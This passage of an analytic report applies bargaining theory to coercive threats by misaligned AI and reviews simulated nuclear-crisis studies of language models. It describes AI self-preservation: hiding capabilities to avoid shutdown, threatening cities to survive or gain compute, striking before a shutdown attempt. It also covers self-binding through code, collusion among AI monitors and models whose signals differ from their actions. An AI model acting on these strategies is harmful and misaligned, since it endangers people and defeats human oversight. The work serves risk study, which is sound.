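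Demands for a little money or extra computing time look more like the strip of coast. But even a minor threat could put an AI's survival at stake, because it would give people who didn't know the AI was dangerous a reason to shut it down. Mohseni finds that, under certain assumptions, a capable AI hides its abilities if it expects people to halt any system they recognise as capable. If the AI values its survival at 1,000 and wants something worth 10, a threat that raises its risk of being shut down by more than one percentage point isn't worth making, even if people are certain to concede.

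### Four cases

The base example can show how dependence and stakes interact. The threat is again to destroy a city, which would do 10,000 of harm to people. The gains from punishing are still 10 for a minor demand and 600 (60 percent of 1,000) when survival is at stake. An AI that depends on people loses 500 by carrying out the threat, while a self-sufficient AI loses 5. Either can back down without losing anything, so A is 0.

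| | Dependent, minor demand | Dependent, survival at stake | Self-sufficient, minor demand | Self-sufficient, survival at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from punishing (G) | 10 | 600 | 10 | 600 |
| Execution cost (C) | 500 | 500 | 5 | 5 |
| Result of punishing (G − C) | −490 | +100 | +5 | +595 |
| What the AI does after a refusal | backs down | punishes | punishes | punishes |
| Chance of punishment in people's eyes (p) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
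| What people do if they are sure compliance brings safety | refuse | concede if that loses them less than 10,000 | concede the coast, losing 10 | concede if that loses them less than 10,000 |

All four results are inferences from the model, and two are fragile. A dependent AI fighting for survival carries out its threat only if doing so raises its chance of surviving by more than 50 percentage points. If people responded by cutting its power, attacking might lower that chance instead, which would give them good reason to doubt the threat.

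The self-sufficient AI with a minor demand is also close to the point of backing down, and would do so if it expected to lose more than 10 by punishing. An AI that no longer needed human workers might still expect that much damage from rival AIs or from people who could reach its data centres.

The survival cases also show why people might refuse a threat they believe. If the program is misaligned and still improving, leaving it running may mean giving up their last chance to stop it, even if they think they are giving up very little. If they expect to lose more than 10,000 by leaving it running, they should switch it off despite the threat. The demand may therefore not be modest for either side.

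### Voters, allies and copies

An AI has no voters, so it doesn't face the domestic audience costs that Fearon described for backing down. This lowers A and makes its threats less believable. But voters also can't punish it for destroying a city, which lowers C and makes its threats more believable. For a catastrophic threat over something small, the lower C probably matters more, because leaders seem rarely able or willing to make A very large.

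Such a threat wouldn't become believable just because outside disapproval didn't affect the AI. In the earlier example, other countries' reactions added 450 to C. Without that 450, an AI with the same other losses as the state would still lose 50 to gain 10.

An AI could acquire an audience for its threats. Goldstein describes how AI systems might govern themselves through online polls, shared funds and sanctions against members that disobeyed. He also suggests admitting AIs to human democracies or helping them found a democratic state, because democracies rarely fight each other. The members of such a community might punish an AI for making a rash threat or for backing down. By inference, the AI would then face pressures like those on an elected leader, though AIs might disapprove of different things than voters do.

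Until then, an AI may depend on human collaborators or on a state that shelters its data centres. Other governments could punish that state even if they couldn't reach the AI, and the state might withdraw its protection to save itself. So disapproval from voters and allies could still restrain an AI indirectly.

How much a protector can restrain an AI depends on whether the AI can replace it. In Mohseni's model, if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, competition leaves each of them no better off than it would be without a deal. This suggests that a state that opposed a catastrophic threat would have little influence if four others were ready to take the AI in. It would have much more if it were the only possible host, or if all five agreed to refuse. However, a sole host might use its influence to protect only its own citizens.

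Allies that are copies of the AI and share its goals have no obvious reason to punish it for doing what they would have done. But people who see one copy back down may conclude that the others would too. Suppose this spoils a later threat worth 5 for each of 100 copies. The AI would then lose 500 by backing down, which is enough to make even the dependent AI with a minor demand carry out its threat, since 10 + 500 is more than 500. People would draw this conclusion only if they recognised the copies as copies and expected them to behave alike.

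### Norms it was taught and norms others enforce

An AI may lack some of the reasons that states have to respect norms. A government that spares enemy civilians can hope its enemy will spare its own, and one that doesn't use nuclear weapons in a war can expect the same in return. Goldstein argues that this restraint depends on similarities between the two sides. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory, so people would have nothing equivalent to spare in return.

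Goldstein illustrates the danger with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore prefers to hold back only if it expects the other to do the same. States can look to precedents and familiar boundaries to judge what the other will do. People and AIs would have no earlier wars to guide them, though he suggests they could create some limits deliberately, for example by giving AIs a territory with recognised borders.

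A misaligned AI might also hold back because training made it reluctant to kill, even though training failed to give it the right goals. Suppose a self-sufficient AI counts a small fraction of the harm to people as a loss to itself. In the minor-demand case, its net gain is 5 and people suffer 10,000 of harm, so it would back down if it weighted that harm at more than 0.05 percent. With its survival at stake, the weight would have to be above 5.95 percent. Even a slight aversion to harming people might therefore prevent a catastrophe over something trivial, but a much stronger one might not be enough when the AI is fighting to survive. These percentages depend on the units used to compare harm to people with harm to the AI.

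Mohseni warns that an AI might learn to care about a measurable substitute for human welfare instead of welfare itself. For example, an AI trained to keep reported deaths low might learn only to stop people from reporting deaths. Experiments with simulated crises offer some evidence about which norms current models have learned.

If training doesn't instil a norm, others have to enforce it. In one version of Mohseni's model, AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, unless monitors catch and punish them. Suppose aligned AIs leave 10 percent of their resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half the misaligned AIs and take 40 percent of what they have, the average penalty is 20 percent, which is more than the 10 percent they gain by leaving nothing. But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, enforcement weakens as misalignment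 spreads among them. Once more than half the population is misaligned, the average penalty is too small to offset the gain, and the misaligned variants take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the AI population they watch.

### Why a self-sufficient AI might not bother to threaten

An AI that would lose almost nothing by fighting has less reason to bargain, because coercing people instead would save it little. Goldstein notes that a model of bargaining doesn't apply to people stepping on anthills, so he confines his analysis to AIs with roughly human levels of power.

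In the standard bargaining model of war that he uses, two sides divide a prize worth 1, and war destroys part of it. If war would destroy 20 percent and each side has an even chance of winning, each expects 0.4 from fighting, so a deal would save 0.2 for them to divide. If the AI has a 99 percent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 percent, the AI expects about 0.98 and people expect about 0.01, so a deal would save only 0.01.

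Warning people may also give them time to prepare. Suppose the AI could take the strip of coast without warning and lose 1 in doing so, for a net gain of 9. If it threatens first and people refuse, it can still take the coast, but they will have prepared and it will lose 4, for a net gain of 6. With s as the chance that people concede, threatening is better only if

**10 × s + 6 × (1 − s) > 9,**

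which means s must be above 75 percent. An AI that could take what it wanted might therefore skip the threat, even if people would probably have believed it. This too is an inference, and it would not hold if the AI wanted something that only living people could give it.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs property and contract rights so that both sides gain from continuing to trade. They set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans", in a passage that Mohseni quotes. Mohseni argues that if such an AI doesn't care about people and they can't harm it, it would count every resource left to people as a loss.

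Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get everything it wants without taking what people have. But an AI with an open-ended goal could always use more land and energy, and it could outbid people for both, leaving them worse off without threatening anyone.

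## Whether people could believe an AI's threats and its promises

The four cases above assumed that people knew what an AI would gain and lose by destroying a city, and so could work out p, the chance of punishment if they refused, and q, the chance of punishment if they complied. In practice they would have to estimate both for a kind of opponent they had never faced.

### Guessing what an AI could do

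Goldstein begins his analysis of war between AI and humanity with disagreement about who would win. Suppose again that war would destroy 20 percent of a prize worth 1. If both sides give the AI a 70 percent chance of winning, the AI expects 0.56 from fighting and people expect 0.24. The total is 0.80, less than the whole prize, so a deal could leave both better off. But if people think they have a 60 percent chance of winning while the AI still thinks it has a 70 percent chance, people expect 0.48. The total is then 1.04, more than the whole prize, so no deal can satisfy both.

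Goldstein thinks such disagreement is unusually likely. Researchers measure AI systems with tests such as multiple-choice questions, and nobody knows how to turn a score into a chance of winning a war. The weapons would be unfamiliar too, since a germ that kills soldiers would not harm a data centre. AI systems also behave unpredictably in situations unlike those in their training. He expects many people to underestimate AI by treating it as a docile tool that could never beat them or need to be bargained with.

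Doubt about ability lowers p just as doubt about willingness does. Suppose people think there is a 20 percent chance that the AI could destroy a city, and a 1 percent chance that it would do so if it could. Then p is 0.2 percent, and with the harm at 10,000 they expect to lose 20 by refusing. They should hand over the coast, which is worth 10 to them. If they think there is only a 5 percent chance that the AI could destroy the city, they expect to lose 5 by refusing and should keep the coast.

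The AI could try to prove its ability, for example by breaking into a power grid, but engineers would then learn which flaw to repair. It could also bluff. Goldstein expects bluffs to have more effect than usual because people know little about what an AI can do. For the same reason, they might dismiss a true claim.

People would find an AI's willingness to follow through at least as hard to judge. A modern AI's strategies emerge in training rather than being written by its designers, and people have little insight into how it will pursue its goals. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the non-profit Effective Altruism Foundation, is mainly about conflicts between AI systems. It notes that AIs lack the signals that evolution gave people, such as visible anger, which can make a threat convincing.

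Clifton also gives a reason to keep p above zero even though punishing would be a mistake. People often reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, which is much like carrying out a threat at a loss. An AI that learned to bargain by imitating people, or by training with other AIs, might learn to do the same.

### Power that keeps growing

Even if both sides agreed about their strength today, they might fail to reach a lasting deal if that strength was going to change. Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year and will have a 90 percent chance next year. The two sides are dividing a prize worth 1 each year, and a war would reduce it to 0.8 in both years, all of which would go to the winner. If people fight now, they expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12. If they wait, the AI can offer them at most the whole prize this year. Next year they could expect only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 from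 fighting, so the stronger AI would have no reason to offer them more than that. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.08 to them, which is less than they expect from attacking now.

Political scientists call this preventive war. Goldstein's examples include Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. He expects AI to grow stronger as companies train it with more data and computing power, and perhaps much faster if AI systems improve their own successors. Sudden jumps in ability are more dangerous than gradual growth, which leaves some room for bargains because the two sides can adjust the terms as they go.

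As an AI grows more powerful, its promises lose more credibility than its threats do. An AI that takes the coast and promises to ask for nothing else may be sincere, but a year later nobody may be able to hold it to its word. Something similar happened in Korea in 1950, according to work by Thomas Christensen that Cebul and colleagues cite. When American troops crossed into North Korea, Mao Zedong concluded that the United States had aggressive aims and dismissed its later promises of restraint.

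An AI's growing power can also make the threats it makes today less believable. If it expects to be able to take the coast next year for a loss of 1, it has little reason to destroy a city over the coast this year for a loss of 500, and it may as well back down and wait. This doesn't apply if it expects its developers to retrain or replace it before then.

A promise to demand nothing more is easier to believe when the demand has an obvious stopping point. Limits in war often rest on focal points, such as shorelines, that both sides recognise, and Goldstein doubts that AI and people would share many. A demand for a strip of coast might stop at a river, but a demand for 10 percent of a company's computing power has no such boundary, because 11 percent would be just as natural. Cebul and colleagues suggest that targets worry more about conceding when later demands are likely to resemble the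 present one, because the threatener then learns more from the concession about how they will respond. An AI that wants more computing power would probably keep wanting it, so its later demands would probably resemble its first.

Goldstein borrows the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing a price list. The list might match each human city with a cluster of computers that an AI would lose if it attacked that city. That could make the limits clear, but the AI would still have to believe that people would destroy the cluster.

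### Binding itself through code

A government can stake its reputation on a threat, but nobody can verify what its president intends, and the next president can drop the policy. An AI might have better ways to bind itself. Clifton considers systems that can show one another how they work, modify themselves or build sophisticated commitment devices. An AI might change its own goals so that it would rather destroy the city than back down, or build a successor whose only purpose is to carry out the threat.

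The clearest model of commitment through code starts from the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two players each choose whether to hold back or attack. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both attack, each gets 1. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each player does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1, even though both would have got 3 by holding back.

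In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. Suppose both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to mine, hold back. Otherwise, attack." The programs match, so both players get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program attacks, and the player who changed gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, which makes the pair a *program equilibrium*.

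The program makes a promise believable by attaching a threat to it, and the same method can support extortion. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the coast example, an AI that can destroy the city can force a loss of 10,000 on people. They lose only 10 by handing over the coast, so there is a program equilibrium in which they hand it over and the AI destroys nothing. There is also one in which people keep the coast and the AI leaves them alone. The theorem doesn't determine which will happen, but the side that binds itself first, and shows that it has, seems to have the advantage.

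Programs that look for an exact match are fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two of them would attack each other if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. Later researchers designed programs that look for a proof of what the other program will do. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe one that holds back only if it can prove that its opponent will hold back too. Two copies of this program hold back if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each seems to be waiting for the other.

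### Why showing the code may not be enough

People can't submit a program for an AI to read, but a threat doesn't require them to, because only the threatener has to show that it is bound. People would still need to understand what the AI showed them. Tennenholtz's program is a single line, but a large neural network consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them whether it would carry out a threat to destroy a city.

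Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency "a strong descriptive assumption". In practice, someone dealing with an AI may be able to question it without seeing its internal workings, or may know only which company made it. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs with more information about each other could sustain more cooperation. Full transparency may therefore be unnecessary for cooperation, though simple programs choosing between two moves are very different from an AI threatening a government.

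Their main worry is that AI agents meant to check one another will collude. If two AIs can understand each other better than people can understand either, they may find it easier to make binding deals with each other than with people. One AI might promise to punish people for what they did to the other, and find that only the other AI believes the promise.

Even if people can read an AI's code, that code may not be what controls its actions. Clifton imagines two robots that exchange their programs and then press buttons. Each can check what the other's program would choose, but not that the program controls the other robot's hand. He suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the information behind it, might help to verify this. They would also have to rule out hidden copies and hidden overrides. He also asks whether an AI that was becoming harder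 to understand would make its commitments early, while people could still check them.

An AI that can rewrite its goals to make a threat believable may be able to rewrite them again after a refusal. If destroying the city would still lose it 490 on balance, it has a strong reason to change them back. To make its threat believable, it would have to remove both its wish and its ability to change them back, and prove that it had done so. Governments face a similar problem when they pass laws that a later parliament can repeal.

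The proof needn't be perfect, because even a small chance that the commitment will hold can be enough to win a small demand.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it can support both cooperation and threats. It also says that most results on new forms of commitment between AIs are still theoretical.

### A launch system and an agent that chooses

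An automated launch system avoids some of these problems because it has little to decide. In the experiments about Estonia, such a system made Russia's threat somewhat more convincing to the public. The fact that a computer is making the threat is not enough reason to expect the same effect.

An AI that chooses what to do is in the same position as Putin in the ordinary version of the scenario. If people refuse its demand, it can weigh what it would gain and lose by carrying out the threat, and it can back down. It may weigh this more carefully than a frightened or angry leader would, which gives people less reason to fear an irrational attack.

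The AI could build a simple launch system and let it decide whether to launch. It would then face the same difficulties as a government, and a very skilled AI might find it even harder to prove that it had no override. People who believed that it could break into almost any computer would suspect that it could break into the launch system too.

### When an AI has too little to lose

If an AI would lose little by destroying a city, its threats are easier to believe but its promises of restraint are harder to believe. This is Pauly's assurance dilemma, and it may be more severe for an AI than for a state. Suppose the AI would gain 10 by destroying the city after a refusal. It might still gain 2 by destroying the city after a concession, perhaps because that would kill some of the people who could switch it off later. Again, it would lose nothing by backing down.

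| Loss from destroying the city (C) | 500 | 5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a refusal (gain of 10) | spares it | destroys it | destroys it |
| After a concession (gain of 2) | spares it | spares it | destroys it |
| What people should do | refuse | concede | refuse |

The threat works only if the loss falls between the two gains, here 2 and 10. If an AI depends on people, its loss may be above 10, so that nobody believes its threat. If it becomes steadily more self-sufficient, its loss may fall into that range and then below 2, at which point nobody believes its promise.

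People wouldn't know exactly where the AI stood, and their uncertainty would help it. In the last column, if they thought the AI had even a 1 percent chance of sparing them after a concession, conceding would be worth 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, ten times the value of the coast. So distrust alone rarely justifies refusing a truly small demand. People have a better reason to refuse if the concession makes the AI stronger. If handing over some computing power raised the chance of another such catastrophe by two percentage points, conceding would lose them 210 rather than 10. That is more than the 100 they would gain, so they would be right to refuse.

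States with great power can reassure others by building a record of restraint. Cebul and colleagues give two reasons why this works. A good record suggests that a state's aims are limited, and a state that wants to coerce others again would damage a reputation it needs if it broke its word. A new AI has no record. An AI that no longer expected to need anything from people would have no reason to protect its reputation with them. If it had behaved well while it was weak, people couldn't tell whether it was restrained or was waiting until it had more power.

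The threat itself may make people doubt a promise to stop once the demand is met. Max Abrahms, whose work Cebul and colleagues discuss, argues that people infer extreme aims from extreme methods, so terrorists who show they will kill make it harder to believe they will ever stop. An AI that threatened a city to get a little computing time might convince people that it wanted much more.

Smaller threats aren't out of proportion to the demand, but the promises that come with them can be even harder to believe. Hammond and colleagues expect advanced AI to be able to extort people with private information, or to hack the AI systems that work for them. They warn that such attacks could become cheaper, more widespread and harder to detect if defences don't keep up. People can believe a threat that is cheap to carry out. But an AI that promises to delete a stolen secret can't easily prove that it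 kept no copy, so it can use the same secret later to make a new demand.

### Contracts instead of threats

If an AI could get modest things lawfully, it would have less reason to threaten anyone. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect companies to build human-level AI systems with goals people don't want. Under present law, they argue, people and these systems would probably be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best course is to permanently disempower or destroy the other. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can, so that the two sides could make many small exchanges instead of one enormous bargain.

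Splitting a deal into small exchanges helps because a side that cheats risks losing the later ones. With the earlier numbers, suppose an AI that cheats gets 5 once and then 1 in each later round, while an honest one gets 3 every time. Honesty is better if each round has more than a 50 percent chance of being followed by another. This is a standard result about repeated games, and Salib and Goldstein's own models may use different numbers.

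The scheme would break down if the AI could make enough without people. If it could make 2 a round alone, the chance of another round would have to be at least two in three to keep it honest. If it could make 4 a round alone, no prospect of future trade would be enough. This is another form of Mohseni's objection that trade protects people only while an AI gains from having them as partners.

Owning property could also restrain an AI, because courts could seize the property. Suppose a self-sufficient AI would lose 5 by destroying the city and gain 10. If it also owned property worth 40 that courts would seize, its loss would rise to 45 and it would back down. But the courts would have to find the property and take it from a powerful owner. The AI could also spend its earnings on chips and robots and so need people less, which means that letting it own property might make it more dangerous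 later.

People would have to keep their side of the bargain too. An AI has little reason to honour a contract with a company that can delete it the next day. Legal rights for AIs might help, since a court could hold the company to its promise. However, courts generally will not enforce promises made under threat of violence. The law could therefore support ordinary trade between people and AIs, but it would not much help either side enforce a deal that settled a threat.

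### Refusing as a policy

People could also decide in advance never to give in. Hammond and colleagues note that commitments can defend against threats as well as support them, and compare this to refusing to negotiate with terrorists. Cebul and colleagues say the United States has a strict reputation for not negotiating with groups that take its citizens hostage. If an AI were sure that people would refuse, threatening them would gain it nothing and would reveal that it was dangerous.

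However, the policy is also hard to believe, because once an AI had truly bound itself to carrying out a threat, people would lose 10,000 by refusing and only 10 by conceding. An AI that expected them to concede for this reason might threaten them anyway. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first and to ignore the other's commitment. If both do so, the city is destroyed, although neither wanted that.

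Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose two sides want a prize worth 10. If only one binds itself to insist on all of it, that side gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither does, they get 5 each. If both do, the result is a disaster in which each loses 95. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each binds itself 5 percent of the time and expects to get 4.75. Disaster happens in about one encounter in 400.

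Clifton suggests a more careful commitment, in which each side promises to carry out its threat only if the other rejects a particular split. An equal split gives each side 5, which is better than 4.75, so both should prefer it. He admits that the scheme could easily fail, because the two sides may choose different splits or disagree about the payoffs. People might also object that it gives a share of the coast to anyone who can threaten a city, which is what a policy of refusal is meant to prevent.

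Another proposal in Clifton's agenda is meant to make threats less harmful when they are carried out. A target could adopt a *surrogate goal*, something it doesn't value but will defend as though it did. For example, people might have an AI negotiate for them and train it to treat the loss of one empty building as seriously as the loss of a city. If the building were slightly easier to destroy, a threatener would do better to threaten the building than the city. The AI would give in as often as the people would have, but if it refused and the threat was carried out, the people would lose only the building.

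The threatener would have to believe that the negotiator really cared about the building, which is the same verification problem in reverse. The threatener could also ignore the negotiator and threaten people directly. Clifton also worries that a target might adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, then a third, and give up more resources each time.

The target of a threat can sometimes stop listening. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which Rita uses an AI assistant to commit herself to something, which leaves Robert with fewer options unless he bypasses the assistant. He may also trust her less afterwards. But an AI threatening a city could announce its demand to the whole world, and the government would then find it hard to claim that it hadn't heard.

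### Switching it off, or failing to agree

A government that doubts both the threat and the promise may try to shut the AI down. Suppose an attempt would succeed 90 percent of the time, and the AI would destroy the city if it failed. The expected loss from trying is 1,000. If handing over the coast would leave a 15 percent chance that a stronger AI destroys a city later, the expected loss from conceding is 1,510 (10 for the coast and 1,500 for the later danger), so attempting the shutdown is better. If the later danger is only 5 percent, the expected loss from conceding falls to 510, and conceding is better. Nobody could estimate these chances with much confidence, and an AI that expected a shutdown attempt might strike first.

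People may disagree about whether to concede. Those who live in the threatened city would probably want to, while those who own the coast, or who expect to be threatened next, might not. Goldstein cites Schelling's example of a man with six bullets facing a crowd of twenty. The crowd could overpower him, but only if its members can coordinate. Goldstein uses this example to suggest ways of keeping AIs from acting together, but an AI could also exploit people's difficulty in coordinating.

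A policy of refusal is especially fragile if the AI needs only one of its targets to give in. Suppose it wants computing power that any of twenty companies could supply, and each company independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all twenty refuse is only about 12 percent. A company that gave in might save itself while making the AI more dangerous to the other nineteen, which would have no promise from the AI.

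## How language models have used threats in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to observe how language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make threats and respond to them, mostly in invented crises. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of imaginary countries and found that most escalated their disputes, in rare cases to nuclear use. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. A set of nuclear crisis games from February 2026 gives more detail about threats than either study.

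### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other had a much larger army.

On every turn, both models chose simultaneously from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities. Each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then produced a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. The signal could include a conditional threat, such as a promise to retaliate if the opponent advanced. The opponent saw the signal and the action only on the next turn, in a record of the last five turns. Payne could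 therefore count how often each model did what it had announced and track what its opponents did next.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional threats made | 34 | 241 | 10 |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Opponents' ratings that called its resolve highly credible | 46% | 51% | 26% |
| Games in which it reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
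| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

### Most threats did not work

Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of the 285 conditional threats, or 27 percent. That is close to the success rate of about 30 percent for real compellent threats, but the two figures measure different things. An opponent in Payne's games counted as de-escalating if it chose a milder action, whether or not it gave anything up. Some of the threats were deterrent, warning against further advances or a nuclear attack.

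GPT-5.2 made 241 threats in about 280 turns and often failed to back them up. In one game about holding an alliance together, it promised "appropriate measures" if its opponent, Claude, used nuclear weapons. Claude carried out a limited nuclear strike on the same turn, having written privately that this was the moment to show how hollow GPT-5.2's pretensions were.

The models judged threats largely by what the threatener had done before. Claude described GPT-5.2 as a bluffer because it had twice signalled nuclear moves and then done something milder. GPT-5.2 still received high ratings for resolve, but Payne thinks this was the wrong kind of credibility because opponents trusted it to hold back and took advantage.

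Claude's mild actions roughly matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. At the middle levels, which run from a nuclear demonstration to a limited nuclear strike, its actions went further than its announcements 70 percent of the time. In these games, this record made its threats more believable but did not clearly make opponents more likely to yield. They de-escalated after only 29 percent of Claude's threats, compared with 27 percent of GPT-5.2's. With only 34 threats from Claude, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

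Payne also doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. If they did so after 15 percent of those turns, the threats probably made de-escalation more likely, but if the figure was 40 percent, they probably made it less likely.

Gemini tried something like Nixon's madman theory. It wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", and its actions matched its signals only half the time. Opponents couldn't tell when to trust it, and it won four of its twelve games against other models. Twelve games are too few to show that the strategy caused the losses.

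### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

In one of these games, the two sides competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Earlier, it could hold back and hope to recover later, but if it had held back on the last turn, it would have lost all the deposits.

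Its opponents had trouble anticipating this. In another game, GPT-5.2 had mostly held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. A target that estimates p from a threatener's record can be badly wrong if the threatener suddenly has more to lose. Similarly, years of good behaviour by an AI might be weak evidence of what it would do an hour before people switched it off.

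Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines and the scenarios. In one game with a deadline, the models read that hesitation would mean annihilation, and in another, defeat would mean the overthrow of the government. The games without deadlines concerned alliances and shifts in power, which were serious but less immediately fatal. GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to the greater danger as well as to the deadlines.

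### Nuclear use without concessions

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one model reached the level of a limited nuclear strike. Payne told Axios that the models cross the nuclear threshold "routinely" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Claude and Gemini showed little sign of being affected by the nuclear taboo, and usually discussed nuclear weapons as one more military option.

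The count does not fully separate threats from attacks. Two of the options above a limited strike are threats, one to destroy major cities and the other a final warning before doing so. A model that chose either counts as having crossed the threshold even if it never fired anything.

The models were more reluctant to destroy cities. Claude threatened to do so in 64 percent of its games but never did. GPT-5.2 limited its planned strikes to military targets. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once, in the scenario where it was told to strike first or be destroyed.

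Eight of the 30 options were concessions, the smallest of which was a symbolic gesture of restraint. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to where they had started, which accounted for 6.9 percent of actions. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models predicted any concession would ruin their reputation.

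### How the rules favoured escalation

The rules of the games offer another explanation. After each turn, territory moved towards whichever side had acted more forcefully, so a model that conceded would lose territory unless its opponent conceded even more. A nuclear strike could therefore win the disputed territory, whereas in a real dispute over a strip of coast, destroying a city would only punish the other side.

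A model that used nuclear weapons lost some of its forces and risked retaliation, but it faced no sanctions, and no allies abandoned it in disgust. In the alliance scenario, allies watched for weakness and would leave a leader who backed down. The rules therefore made G and A large and left out much of C, which removed most of the disproportion before anyone made a threat. The high rate of nuclear use is poor evidence that models would ignore sanctions or the loss of allies if they faced them.

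Victories also don't show that threats persuaded anyone. In Claude's game against itself, one side had almost lost by turn 5. On turn 7 it threatened the other side's cities, while the other side made a lesser nuclear threat. The scoring treated the threat against cities as the more forceful action and gave the side that made it enough territory to win at once, though the loser hadn't agreed to anything. Payne's rules gave threats against cities their full weight only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, so threats counted for less when no action had backed them up.

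Gemini made one threat that resembles the ones this report is about. On the last turn of a game over the mineral deposits, it threatened to launch a full nuclear attack on GPT-5.2's cities unless GPT-5.2 immediately stopped all operations. It didn't launch the attack, and GPT-5.2 won the game. This didn't test how a model responds to a disproportionate threat, because the game ended before GPT-5.2 could see the message. The stakes were also high, since the models had read that losing the deposits would leave their country technologically obsolete.

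### Criticism of the study

Other writers have objected to parts of the design and to how people have used the results. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, discusses the accidents that Payne added to imitate the confusion of war. When a model took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the game would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe, and never with a milder one. These accidents occurred 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action in both cases, but one passage in Payne's paper still describes it as willing to escalate to all-out nuclear war. Elsewhere in the paper, he clearly distinguishes the accidents from the model's choices.

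Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide data about language models but little evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They also think the models' aggression is unsurprising. Classic books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at much greater length than accepting defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons so that enemies will believe them, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would learn the exaggerations and miss many of the doubts.

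This matters less if the question is how an AI would behave, since a misaligned AI might have learned from the same texts. But a human government might have been more frightened than Claude was by the threats GPT-5.2 made in Payne's games, even if Claude was right to dismiss them. TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* quotes a commentator, Johnson, who thinks AI may make threats appear more credible. Payne's games can't test this, because both the threatener and the target were models.

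Twenty-one games are also very few once divided among three models and two kinds of deadline. For example, Payne supports his claim that believable threats can speed up a war with Claude's game against itself, in which both sides had high credibility and one won in seven turns. But GPT-5.2 also had high credibility when it played itself, and that game lasted the full 40 turns with no nuclear strike.

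### A larger test of nuclear choices

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) used far more questions, but much simpler ones. Two experts in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios, 76 about a crisis or war and the rest about arms control or the spread of nuclear weapons. In the crisis scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed country and chose one of five options: not escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force.

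The researchers created 9,514 prompts by varying the country and some of the wording, then ran each prompt five times on each of eight models. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and four Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3).

The models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of their answers to the crisis scenarios, depending on the model. Each model chose a nuclear attack in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never chose one. Like governments, the models were far more willing to threaten than to attack.

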